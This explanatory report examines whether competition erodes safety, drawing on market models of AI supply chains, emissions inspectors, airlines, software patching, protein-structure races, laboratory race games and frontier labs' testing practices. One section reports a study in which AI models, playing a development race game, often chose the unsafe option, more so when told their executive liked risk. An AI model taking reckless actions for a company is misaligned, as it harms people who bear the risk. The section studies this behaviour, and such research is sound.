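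Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers already make these companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products. The companies still race, but these pressures raise the lowest level of safety at which they can compete.

Incentives for safety may fail if AI advances in a sudden leap. A company years ahead of its competitors could profit from undermining them or seizing resources, whatever customers think of its product. Askell and colleagues concluded that checks before release, such as industry rules or international oversight, might then work better than penalties afterwards.

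Even well-informed customers will pay only to avoid harm they care about. A court that buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend may be satisfied with it, while the defendants suffer from its biases. Askell and colleagues also give the example of facial recognition, which a buyer could use to suppress political speech. Microsoft called for regulation that would make companies invest in safeguards. Without such regulation, a company that paid for safeguards might never recover the cost, because the safeguards protect people who are not its customers.

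### Safety in an AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which safety is profitable. One company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may lose its reputation or pay a fine. The provider doesn't bear these losses directly.

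The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add safety training using its own data, and then the agencies compete for customers. More training data always reduces accidents, but with diminishing returns.

Suppose one agency improves its chatbot enough to save $100,000 in accident costs at its current volume of business. With lower costs it can profitably take more bookings, some of them from its rivals, and prices fall. The table shows who gains and by how much, in thousands of dollars, calculated from Tsoy's equations. Substitutability measures how similar the agencies' services are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

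| Market | The agency gains | Its rivals lose | Customers gain | Everyone in the market gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five agencies, substitutability 0.8 | 141 | 103 | 81 | 119 |
| Two agencies, substitutability 0.5 | 107 | 27 | 60 | 140 |

In the first market, the agency would pay up to $141,000 for the improvement, although the five agencies together gain only $38,000 from it. The agency would pay this much because the improvement takes business from the other four. The same motive led the firms in Loury's patent race to overspend on research. Here it leads the agencies to do more safety work than in the joint benchmark.

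How much more depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If doubling the training data halves the avoidable accident costs, each of the five agencies builds up 91% more safety training than would maximise their joint profit, and 9% more than would be best for the agencies and their customers together. With two agencies, each builds up 15% more than would maximise joint profit, but 13% less than would be best for agencies and customers together. Neither benchmark counts accident harm that the agencies don't pay for, so the second is not the social benchmark.

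Adding competitors has a different effect from making the existing ones more alike. With substitutability at 0.8, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's level of safety training by 20%, because a smaller agency has fewer bookings over which to spread the cost.

### Who pays the provider for safety?

The provider can train the model once for everybody, but the fees it can charge may not cover the cost. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $400,000 and save each of five agencies $150,000 on their own training, or $750,000 in total. If the provider negotiates with each agency separately and gets half of the gain, it can raise its fees by only $375,000 in total, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be willing to pay more as a group, but each negotiates its own fee after the provider has decided whether to train.

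In this case the agencies do the training themselves, so their customers are just as safe and the industry wastes money. If the agencies do no training of their own, the provider's choice affects safety directly, and competition among the agencies can strengthen its incentive to improve safety. Suppose the provider can save each of the five agencies $100,000 in accident costs. An agency without the improvement would lose business to the others, so each would pay up to $141,000 for it. A provider that gets half of that amount from each agency collects about $350,000, while the industry gains only about $190,000. The provider may therefore invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, but still less than would be best for everyone in the market, including customers, who together gain about $600,000.

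The $350,000 figure is based on agencies paying a fixed subscription. If they instead pay for each unit of text the model processes, the provider gains less from each improvement and invests less in safety.

Tsoy's model differs from a race model in that safety training doesn't delay anybody's launch or make the chatbot less useful, and the model leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy expects a market with several providers to have lower fees but the same level of safety, as long as customers find it hard to switch. The model therefore gives no reason to expect competition between frontier labs to make them more careful, since the competition that rewards safety is between their customers.

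### What regulation adds

A minimum standard has no effect in Tsoy's model if the market already exceeds it. Suppose the agencies would reach a safety level of 100 without any rules. If a law makes the provider supply 60, the agencies cut their contribution to 40 and the chatbots are no safer. If the law makes the provider supply 120, the level rises to 120 and the agencies stop training. A standard of 120 for the finished chatbots also raises the level to at least 120, however the provider and the agencies divide the work.

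In this model, a standard never lowers safety. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model of one provider and one business, in which weak regulation could reduce safety. But a strict standard reduces profits, and if it is too strict, the agencies may give up using AI or the provider may leave the market.

Moving liability from the agencies to the provider doesn't change safety if total liability stays the same, because the provider recovers its new costs through higher fees. Adding new liability raises safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly shrinks the business, which leaves less reason to invest in it.

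Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. Whoever checks compliance also has customers and competitors, and in one industry that has undermined the rules.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested and licenses private garages to do the testing. The state sets the fee at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail.

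*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after controlling for the neighbourhood and the car's age, mileage, make and model. Only 7% of cars failed, so another garage nearby meant that about one in a hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

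Garages could also be more lenient in crowded areas because they learn tricks from each other. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. These garages did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. New garages, which had few regular customers, were more lenient when facing competition than established ones.

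The fee matters less to a garage than the repair work that follows. A car can need more than $2,000 of service and repairs a year, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. The state tried to enforce the rules. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Better rules may not remove the pressure. Sweden designed its vehicle inspection market to discourage this kind of cheating, but a study of 22.5 million roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015 found that competition still made inspectors more lenient (Habte and Holm, 2022, *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*). If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors could face the same temptation.

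### Airlines and their profits

Airline passengers want safety, while drivers try to avoid paying for it, and a crash is hard to hide. But passengers can't inspect an airline's maintenance, so an airline that is short of money might cut back on it without anyone noticing for a while.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their profits in the previous year. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, but the relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, so it doesn't just reflect some airlines having better managers.

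The relationship between profits and accidents was clearest for the smaller airlines in the sample. Among the largest, profits had no clear effect, perhaps because regulators watched those airlines more closely or because they could borrow more easily.

Rose measured profits rather than competition, but these results suggest that competition could make small airlines less safe if it lowers their profits. However, the United States let airlines compete freely on fares and routes from 1978, and Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards.

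A newer study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 suggests that low profits do not always make an airline more dangerous. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen found that airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. One explanation is that an airline just short of its goal can reach it by cutting safety spending, whereas one far from its goal in either direction has less to gain.

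### How fast do software companies fix security flaws?

Software offers a more direct test of competition, because many companies' products can share the same flaw. In *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) measured how long companies took to release a patch, an update that repairs a flaw. Companies released patches 52 days sooner on average because of competition for customers, who can compare how quickly rivals respond.

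A second effect, of about 24 days, came from the threat of disclosure. When one company patches a shared flaw, attackers can learn about it and use it against products that are still unpatched, even in other markets. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), by Arora, Forman and colleagues, also supports both a direct effect from rivals and an indirect one from companies in other markets. Publicity alone also helps. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that companies release patches sooner when somebody makes the flaw public.

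The results differ for free software. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, examined 586 web browser flaws from 2007 to 2016 and found that companies patched faster when the market was more concentrated. Browser companies earn most of their money from search advertising, so they compete for users on quality alone.

In Jo's model, each firm's share of users depends on how secure its product is compared with its rivals' products, and each firm's level of security is proportional to the square root of (n − 1)/n², where n is the number of firms. A monopolist provides no security because its users have no other firm to switch to. Each firm provides the most security when there are two firms, 80% as much when there are five, and 60% as much when there are ten. With many rivals, each firm has a small share of the users, so it gains fewer by improving. Loyal users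 also weaken the incentive. If half of all users would never switch, every firm provides 29% less security. This fits Jo's finding that a very dominant company patches more slowly.

Arora and colleagues measured competition by counting the companies affected by the same flaw, while Jo used market shares among browsers. Their results on company size also differ. In the 2005 study, a company with 10% higher sales released its patches about 2.5 days earlier, but among browser companies, the more dominant ones were slower to release them for a given number of rivals.

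Patching quickly is also different from releasing a safe product. In the model in *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), competition leads the firm with the more valuable product to release it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but also to invest more in fixing them. Customers may be better off because they get the product sooner. Fast patching can make up for an early release when the patch arrives in time to stop the harm, but not when the product has already done irreversible harm.

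### Who sees the harm, and who wants it prevented?

Competition led software companies to release patches faster, but it also led emissions testers to pass cars that should have failed. In both cases, companies gave customers what they wanted. Software buyers wanted protection from attackers, whereas drivers wanted their cars to pass even though other people would breathe the pollution.

| Case | Who suffers | Can the customer see it? | Does the customer want it prevented? | Association with competition |
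|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Mostly users | Often, once the flaw is public | Yes | Faster patches for many products, but slower ones for free browsers |
| Airline accidents | Passengers and crew | After an accident, but not the maintenance behind it | Yes | No rise in accident risk after deregulation |
| Emissions tests | The public | The driver sees the result | Usually not, if it means failing | More lenient tests |

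Evidence from a wider range of companies suggests that competition can also punish bad behaviour. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises research in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that engaged in misconduct later lost ground in their markets, but the loss was significant only if they faced strong competition, which lets customers punish a company by switching to a rival.

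AI products can fall into any of these categories. A business that loses money when its chatbot invents a refund policy is harmed by the product it bought, like a buyer of software with a security flaw. A customer who wants help with a fraud is more like the driver of a polluting car, because the harm falls on other people, and will prefer whichever model refuses least. Competition could therefore make the same AI model both more accurate and easier to misuse.

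In 2026 there was still little direct evidence of how much AI buyers would pay for safety. Tsoy assumes that businesses lose money from accidents but doesn't estimate how much or test whether safer models earn higher fees. The subscribers who sued four AI companies that September complained that development was too slow, but four plaintiffs are too few to represent the whole market.

Even a buyer who worries about catastrophe has little reason to pay to prevent one. Suppose a business could reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million if it switched to a more careful lab. Switching would be worth $1 million to society, but only $10 to the business if it would lose $10 million in the disaster.

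## Do races lower quality and safety when they are tested?

Whether or not customers reward careful work, competitors in a race also fear that a rival will finish first. Economists have studied the effects of this fear using patent records, protein research and laboratory games. These tests show whether people hurry and what they skip when they do. They don't show how much a shared danger would restrain people, because none of them involves a technology that could ruin everyone.

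### Do firms race at all?

If patent-race models are right, firms should respond to each other's research. In *Racing To Invest*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested this in the drug industry, where a patent makes coming first especially valuable. They used internal data on individual research programmes from ten major companies to check whether a company put more money into a field when its rivals did. The companies' investments were only weakly related once they allowed for scientific advances that made a field more promising for everyone. A company's research also tended to be more productive when its rivals' research went well, which looks more like shared knowledge than a race for a single prize.

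A weak correlation doesn't rule out racing. In some of the models, a firm level with its rival speeds up when the rival does, while a firm far behind gives up, and these two reactions could cancel out in the average.

Josh Lerner's 1997 study looks at disk drives, an industry where the leader is easy to identify because customers want drives that store more data in the same space. Between 1971 and 1988, the firms trailing the leader were the most likely to bring out a better drive. In Harris and Vickers' main model, by contrast, the leader makes more effort than the laggard. But Lerner observed new products rather than effort, and a firm that can learn from the leader's drive may need less effort to improve its own.

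In 2020, Neil Thompson and Jeffrey Kuhn identified patent races by looking for applicants who tried to patent the same invention at nearly the same time. They found that such races were common, particularly in information technology, and that winners did more follow-up research than losers. Coming first can therefore have lasting effects, as the models assume. None of these three studies measured whether the racing firms did worse or more dangerous work.

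### Why protein structures allow a test

The closest field test of racing and quality comes from biology. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so knowing the protein's shape is useful. A team finds the shape by growing crystals of the protein, exposing them to X-rays and fitting a three-dimensional model to the resulting pattern. It then deposits the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

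*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses this archive because it records information that is hidden in most fields. The archive groups near-identical proteins, which reveals when two teams were working on the same one. It also records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the structure, and it scores every structure for quality. One score measures how much detail the X-ray data contain, and another measures how well the finished model fits data that the team set aside. A team can improve both scores by taking more time.

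They also needed to estimate how valuable each project looked before anyone had finished it. To do this, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the result, using only facts known in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. The prediction is rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in actual citations.

As in Loury's patent race, the scientists in their theory can't see how far their rivals have got. Suppose that publishing first is worth 100 to a scientist and being beaten is worth 40. Another month of work would add 2 to the value of the paper, but a rival team, if there is one, has a 5% chance of publishing in that month. If the scientist is 90% sure that a rival exists, waiting loses 2.7 on average, more than the 2 it gains, so it is better to publish now. If the chance of a rival is only 10%, waiting loses 0.3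 on average, so it is better to work the extra month.

More important projects attract more rivals, so the theory predicts that scientists will do their most hurried work on the most important questions.

### What happened to the most promising structures

Hill and Stein studied about 16,000 newly solved protein structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, and compared those at the 90th percentile of scientific potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race between two teams, about 60% above the rate for low-potential ones. Teams took almost 22 months to finish a low-potential structure and about two and a half months less to finish a high-potential one. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a drop that would take an average structure to about the 24th percentile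 if the scores follow a bell curve.

Hill and Stein compared each senior scientist's projects only with that scientist's other projects, in case quality fell only because less careful scientists chose the more exciting proteins. The fall in quality was still about 0.5 standard deviations, but the difference in speed was too uncertain to count as evidence.

Exciting proteins might also be harder to work with. Controlling for protein size, which predicts quality well, reduced the estimated effect by only about a tenth. But size is an imperfect measure of difficulty, so Hill and Stein also looked for scientists who had less reason to hurry and worked on similar proteins.

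Structural-genomics groups provide a useful comparison because they lose less than other laboratories if another team publishes first. They are publicly funded to solve a wide range of protein structures and make them available to everyone, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories. If structures of important proteins were lower in quality only because those proteins are harder to solve, quality should fall by the same amount in both kinds of laboratory.

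| Change from low to high potential | Structural-genomics groups | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | about 2 months more | about 2½ months less |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.26 lower | 0.65 lower |

The figures in the table follow from the paper's regression estimates. The difference in quality, about 0.4 standard deviations, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. It may be too low, because structural-genomics groups may also care a little about being first.

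One result fits less well. Teams that were actually in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein attribute this to how they had to measure races. The archive shows only the races that took place, but a scientist may hurry for fear of a rival who doesn't exist, or work calmly because they don't know about a rival who does.

To get around this, they compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses, but they aren't more complex. They were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the estimates imply that this extra competition shortened the work by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. This method attributes the whole difference in quality to competition, which would be wrong if human proteins differ in some other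 way that affects quality.

### Asking scientists what they would skip

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having promising early results. They randomly told some that there was less than a 10% chance that another team was working on the same thing, and others that the chance was above 90%. The first group expected to take 17 months to finish, and the second expected to take 11 months.

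Competition had a much smaller effect on the checks scientists planned. Those who expected a rival scored 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions, which included repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis. The reduction was 5% to 10% for the more substantial precautions, which were repeating the main experiment and running additional experiments.

A wider survey with 8,237 complete responses gave similar results. Competition lowered the index of precautions in 10 of the 11 groups of scientists, which ranged from ecologists to physicists. But fewer than one in ten of those contacted took part, and people may not want to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip precautions. Stated intentions are also weaker evidence than observed behavior, although the random assignment makes it easier to tell what caused the difference in responses.

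### The cost of doing it again

Hurried work is not always wasteful. Suppose an ornithologist, worried about a rival, publishes a survey of egg proteins from 350 species instead of 700. Someone else can survey the other 350 without repeating any work, and everyone gets the first half sooner.

Improving a poor protein structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. Suppose a team could produce a good structure in a year but publishes a poor one after six months. If another team then spends a year producing the good one, the two teams have spent a total of 18 months on work the first could have done in a year.

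Teams often repeated structures that others had already published. These later versions closed about 75% of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to competition, but the best version appeared an average of 4.1 years after the first. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work since 1971 cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, assuming about $120,000 per structure. The range is wide because it is difficult to tell which teams repeated a structure to improve it.

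Low-quality protein structures can also matter while researchers wait for better ones. Designing a drug around a protein requires a fairly detailed structure, and about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of one common standard for drug design.

Structural biologists once had a custom for avoiding races. If a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it to finish the job. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained, and scientists became secretive. Some journals have since promised to judge a paper on its merits even if a rival has just published the same result. Like a windfall clause, this narrows the gap between winning and losing. Hill and Stein did not test whether the promise makes scientists more careful.

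### From quality to safety

Much of this could apply to safety work, because a frontier lab that spends another month on testing also risks a rival releasing first. Scientists hurried even though the archive's quality scores are public, so publishing safety scores for AI models might not stop labs from rushing if customers and investors mainly reward whoever releases first.

The results also show how a larger prize can reduce care. In science, a more valuable result attracts more rivals, so each scientist is more likely to be beaten. In the earlier example, where the number of firms was fixed, doubling the market made no difference to the two firms with products to test.

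The main difference is that a laboratory that produces a bad protein structure survives the mistake, and so do its rivals. Scientists might take more care if a mistake could end everyone's research, but the protein data can't show whether they would.

Another difference is how easy the damage is to repair. A lab can sometimes fix a fault with an update, but if the fault comes from training, the lab may have to retrain the model, much as a biologist needs a new crystal.

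### Races in the laboratory

In a 2019 experiment, Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex decided which players of a research game faced a competitor. Players collected information to guess the right answer, and those with a competitor could lose their reward if the competitor guessed first. They guessed with less information and were right less often than the other players. This is the most direct evidence that fear of being beaten makes people less careful, although a wrong guess in the game harmed nobody else.

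Earlier patent-race experiments, such as Daniel Zizzo's 2002 test of the Harris and Vickers model, measured effort, not care.

Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play a game based on the model of Han, Pereira and colleagues. Each player ran a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

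Unsafe development also earned more in each round, but a winner who had chosen it could lose everything. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. Players who lost the race did not face it.

The table shows how many points a player can expect to earn if both players stick to one option throughout a race of average length (nine rounds).

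| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player does better by being unsafe whatever the other does. At 60% and 90%, two players who each stick to one option are in a coordination game, but players can switch between rounds. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe round wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that round carries a risk of only 10% even when the maximum is 90%, and the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59. So in every treatment, a player who wanted to get slightly ahead had a reason to be unsafe at least once.

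### What the players did

After exclusions, Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 338 people in 172 pairs. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%.

People were no safer at 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that they would be. Players who avoided risk in a separate gambling task did not choose the safe option more often in the race.

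Players made unsafe choices less often when the maximum risk was 60% than when it was 10%, but this difference may not be a response to risk. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and about 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. Once the researchers allowed for differences such as nationality and age, they found no clear effect of the maximum risk.

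Players responded much more clearly to each other. After adjusting for a player's own last choice and position in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. For a player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafely, that would raise the chance to about 70%. Carelessness seems to have spread from one player to the other, which is the concern behind many race models. However, the figure does not isolate the effect of one unsafe move, because the players had been influencing each other's choices since the first round.

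The evidence that falling behind made players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is statistically significant in only one of the four versions of the analysis that include race position, and only after both players had chosen the safe option. The table uses that version's estimates to show how being one step further ahead changed the odds of an unsafe choice.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step ahead |
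|---|---|
| Both players safe | 26% lower |
| Player safe, opponent unsafe | 7% lower |
| Player unsafe, opponent safe | 19% higher |
| Both players unsafe | 23% higher |

If the estimates are right, a player who had just been unsafe was therefore more likely to be unsafe again when ahead. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so people who like taking risks tend to end up in front, and this might explain the pattern better than how it feels to lead. It would also hide some of the effect of falling behind, if there is one.

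The findings about opponents and race position come from exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their original predictions failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The study also had no group of players without a rival, so it can't show that competition itself made people less safe. It didn't test a hazard externality either, because one player's setback never hurt the other.

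### When AI models play the same game

Companies may increasingly leave decisions like these to AI systems. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. It was 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, close to the human figure of 56%, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

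The next table gives the share of unsafe choices at each level of maximum risk. The shares for AI models cover whole races, while those for people cover the second round onward. The last row is from an evolutionary model of the game, in which players copy strategies that earn more.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
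| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Neither people nor any of these AI models showed the sudden switch to safety between 60% and 90% risk that the evolutionary model predicts. Letting players act more randomly brought the model's predictions closer to human behaviour, but Fernández Domingos and Han chose the amount of randomness to fit the data. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, came closest to a sudden switch, acting unsafely in almost every round at low risk and in almost none at high risk.

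The opponent's last move best predicted an unsafe choice for people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the players best predicted one for GPT-5-nano. Individual people varied much more than copies of the same AI model did, so an AI model that matches the human average doesn't necessarily behave like a person.

Instructions mattered far more than any of this. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as willing to take large risks instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An AI system's caution in making such decisions for a company might therefore depend mostly on the company's instructions.

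In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players rose. But the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

It is also unclear how well the AI models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, and renaming the two options could change its choices. Larger models may do better, but until somebody tests them, their choices are poor evidence of how an AI system would behave in a real race.

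### Which predictions have held up?

The table covers the field studies and experiments described here, along with the patent-race experiment by Kassab and Xie.

| Prediction | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms respond strongly to rivals' research spending | Drug companies' investments were only weakly related | Contradicted in one industry |
| The leader tries harder than the laggard | Kassab and Xie found this, but Zizzo did not, and disk-drive makers that were behind innovated more | Supported once, contradicted twice |
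| The race turns into something like a monopoly as the gap widens | Zizzo found that it did not | Contradicted in one experiment |
| A more valuable prize attracts more rivals | High-potential proteins were more often in races | Supported |
| Fear of being beaten makes people faster and less careful | Protein structures, the survey of scientists and the research game | Supported |
| Competitors that fall behind take more risks | One of four versions of the analysis by Fernández Domingos and Han | Weakly supported |
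| One competitor's carelessness spreads to others | Players were more often unsafe after an unsafe move by their opponent | Supported, but only by exploratory analysis |
| A greater private risk makes competitors more careful | People were no safer at 90% than at 60% | Contradicted in one experiment |
| More competitors mean less safety | Two AI models showed no steady pattern | Untested in people and firms |
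| A danger shared by all competitors restrains them | None | Untested |
| Safer technology tempts competitors to take more risk | None | Untested |
| Competitors slow down if they can see that a rival has | None | Untested |

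## Have AI companies cut safety work under competitive pressure?

Studies of scientists and game players could measure carelessness directly, but outsiders studying frontier labs depend on what the companies publish, what employees tell reporters and what people write when they quit. According to these sources, OpenAI gave its testers far less time in 2025 than in 2023. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its central safety promise, partly because it could not count on its rivals to do the same work. But both companies publish more about the dangers of their models than they used to, and automation may partly explain the shorter testing.

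### What would count as evidence?

A company can do less safety work than last year without skimping. If tests become cheaper, it can spend less on them and be just as careful. If its models become more dangerous, though, it may fall further short of the joint or social benchmark even if it tests as much as before. Nobody knows where either benchmark lies for a real lab, so the record can show at most whether safety work rose or fell.

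The companies' own policies determine much of what outsiders can see. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers similar dangers.

| Evidence | What it leaves out | What the two policies promise to disclose |
|---|---|---|
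| Safety spending, staff or share of computing power | Whether the work is any good | Nothing |
| Testing time before a release | How many people and machines did the testing | Nothing |
| Safety documents | Tests the company decided not to run | OpenAI: test results for major releases. Anthropic: a report on its models' risks every three to six months |
| Written commitments | Whether the company keeps them | The policies themselves, with a list of changes |

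The share of computing power devoted to safety would be the most useful figure for testing models like Gan's, in which safety research competes with other work for chips. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported the following year that the team had never received anything close to that. Jan Leike, the critic of the windfall clause, led the team until he resigned in May 2024, and it dissolved when he left, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*. The broken promise shows that safety work lost out to other priorities, but not that competition from rivals was the reason.

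Staff numbers can mislead even when they are available. If a company goes from 50 safety researchers among 500 employees to 200 among 4,000, its safety staff has quadrupled but fallen from 10% to 5% of employees.

### From six months of testing to a few days

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers now had only days. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become shorter and less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* attributes the hurry to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, and quotes a current tester who thought the company should have been growing more cautious.

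OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its new framework, published four days after the newspaper's report, fits that reply. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, and OpenAI's safety advisers can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. The company said it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up.

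More frequent releases can shorten each round of testing without reducing the total. A company that launches two models a year and tests each for 12 weeks does 24 weeks of testing, the same as if it launched 12 models and tested each for two weeks. Two weeks may be enough when each model is only a small step beyond the last.

But some dangers take a long time to find, and tests for them can inform a decision to launch only if the company is willing to wait for the results. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people make biological weapons, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

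### Reports that arrived after the model

A system card, or model card, describes a model's abilities and the tests its developer ran. If the card comes out after the model, customers and outside researchers can't check those tests before people start using the model.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model and that the release was only experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model, though the promise covers only models that OpenAI counts as frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

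Late safety reports are weak evidence of skimping on tests, since a company may finish its tests on time and be slow to write them up. They are better evidence that the company didn't think it needed to publish the results before launching.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, asks outside experts to grade companies on safety. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got grades in the D range. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored slightly higher than in the July edition. But the experts could grade only what they could find out, so a company that tests carefully and publishes little would score badly.

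### When a rival is careless

OpenAI's framework allows it to require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, among the clause's critics.

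The last condition limits how far companies can lower each other's safeguards. Suppose two labs have safeguards that rate 90 and 70 out of 100, and both adopt the same clause. The first could drop to just above 70, but the second could not drop at all, because it would then be less careful than the first. If a third lab had safeguards that rate 20, and the other conditions were met, both of the more careful labs could drop to just above 20. The least careful competitor therefore determines how low the others can go, much as the most reckless player determines the risk in Polborn's model.

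The condition about overall risk resembles Tan's argument that a danger doesn't count if a rival is going to create it anyway. This reasoning is reasonable if criminals could get the same help from the rival's model, but less so if OpenAI's model is more capable or has many more users. OpenAI makes this judgement itself, and its leaders can reject their safety advisers' advice.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop

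Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, in September 2023. The policy's central promise, still present in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. This did not depend on what anyone else did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with plans it expected to carry out regardless of what its rivals did, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone.

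Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. And no company could meet some of the strictest requirements by itself. For example, keeping the most capable government hackers from stealing a model would probably take help from national security agencies.

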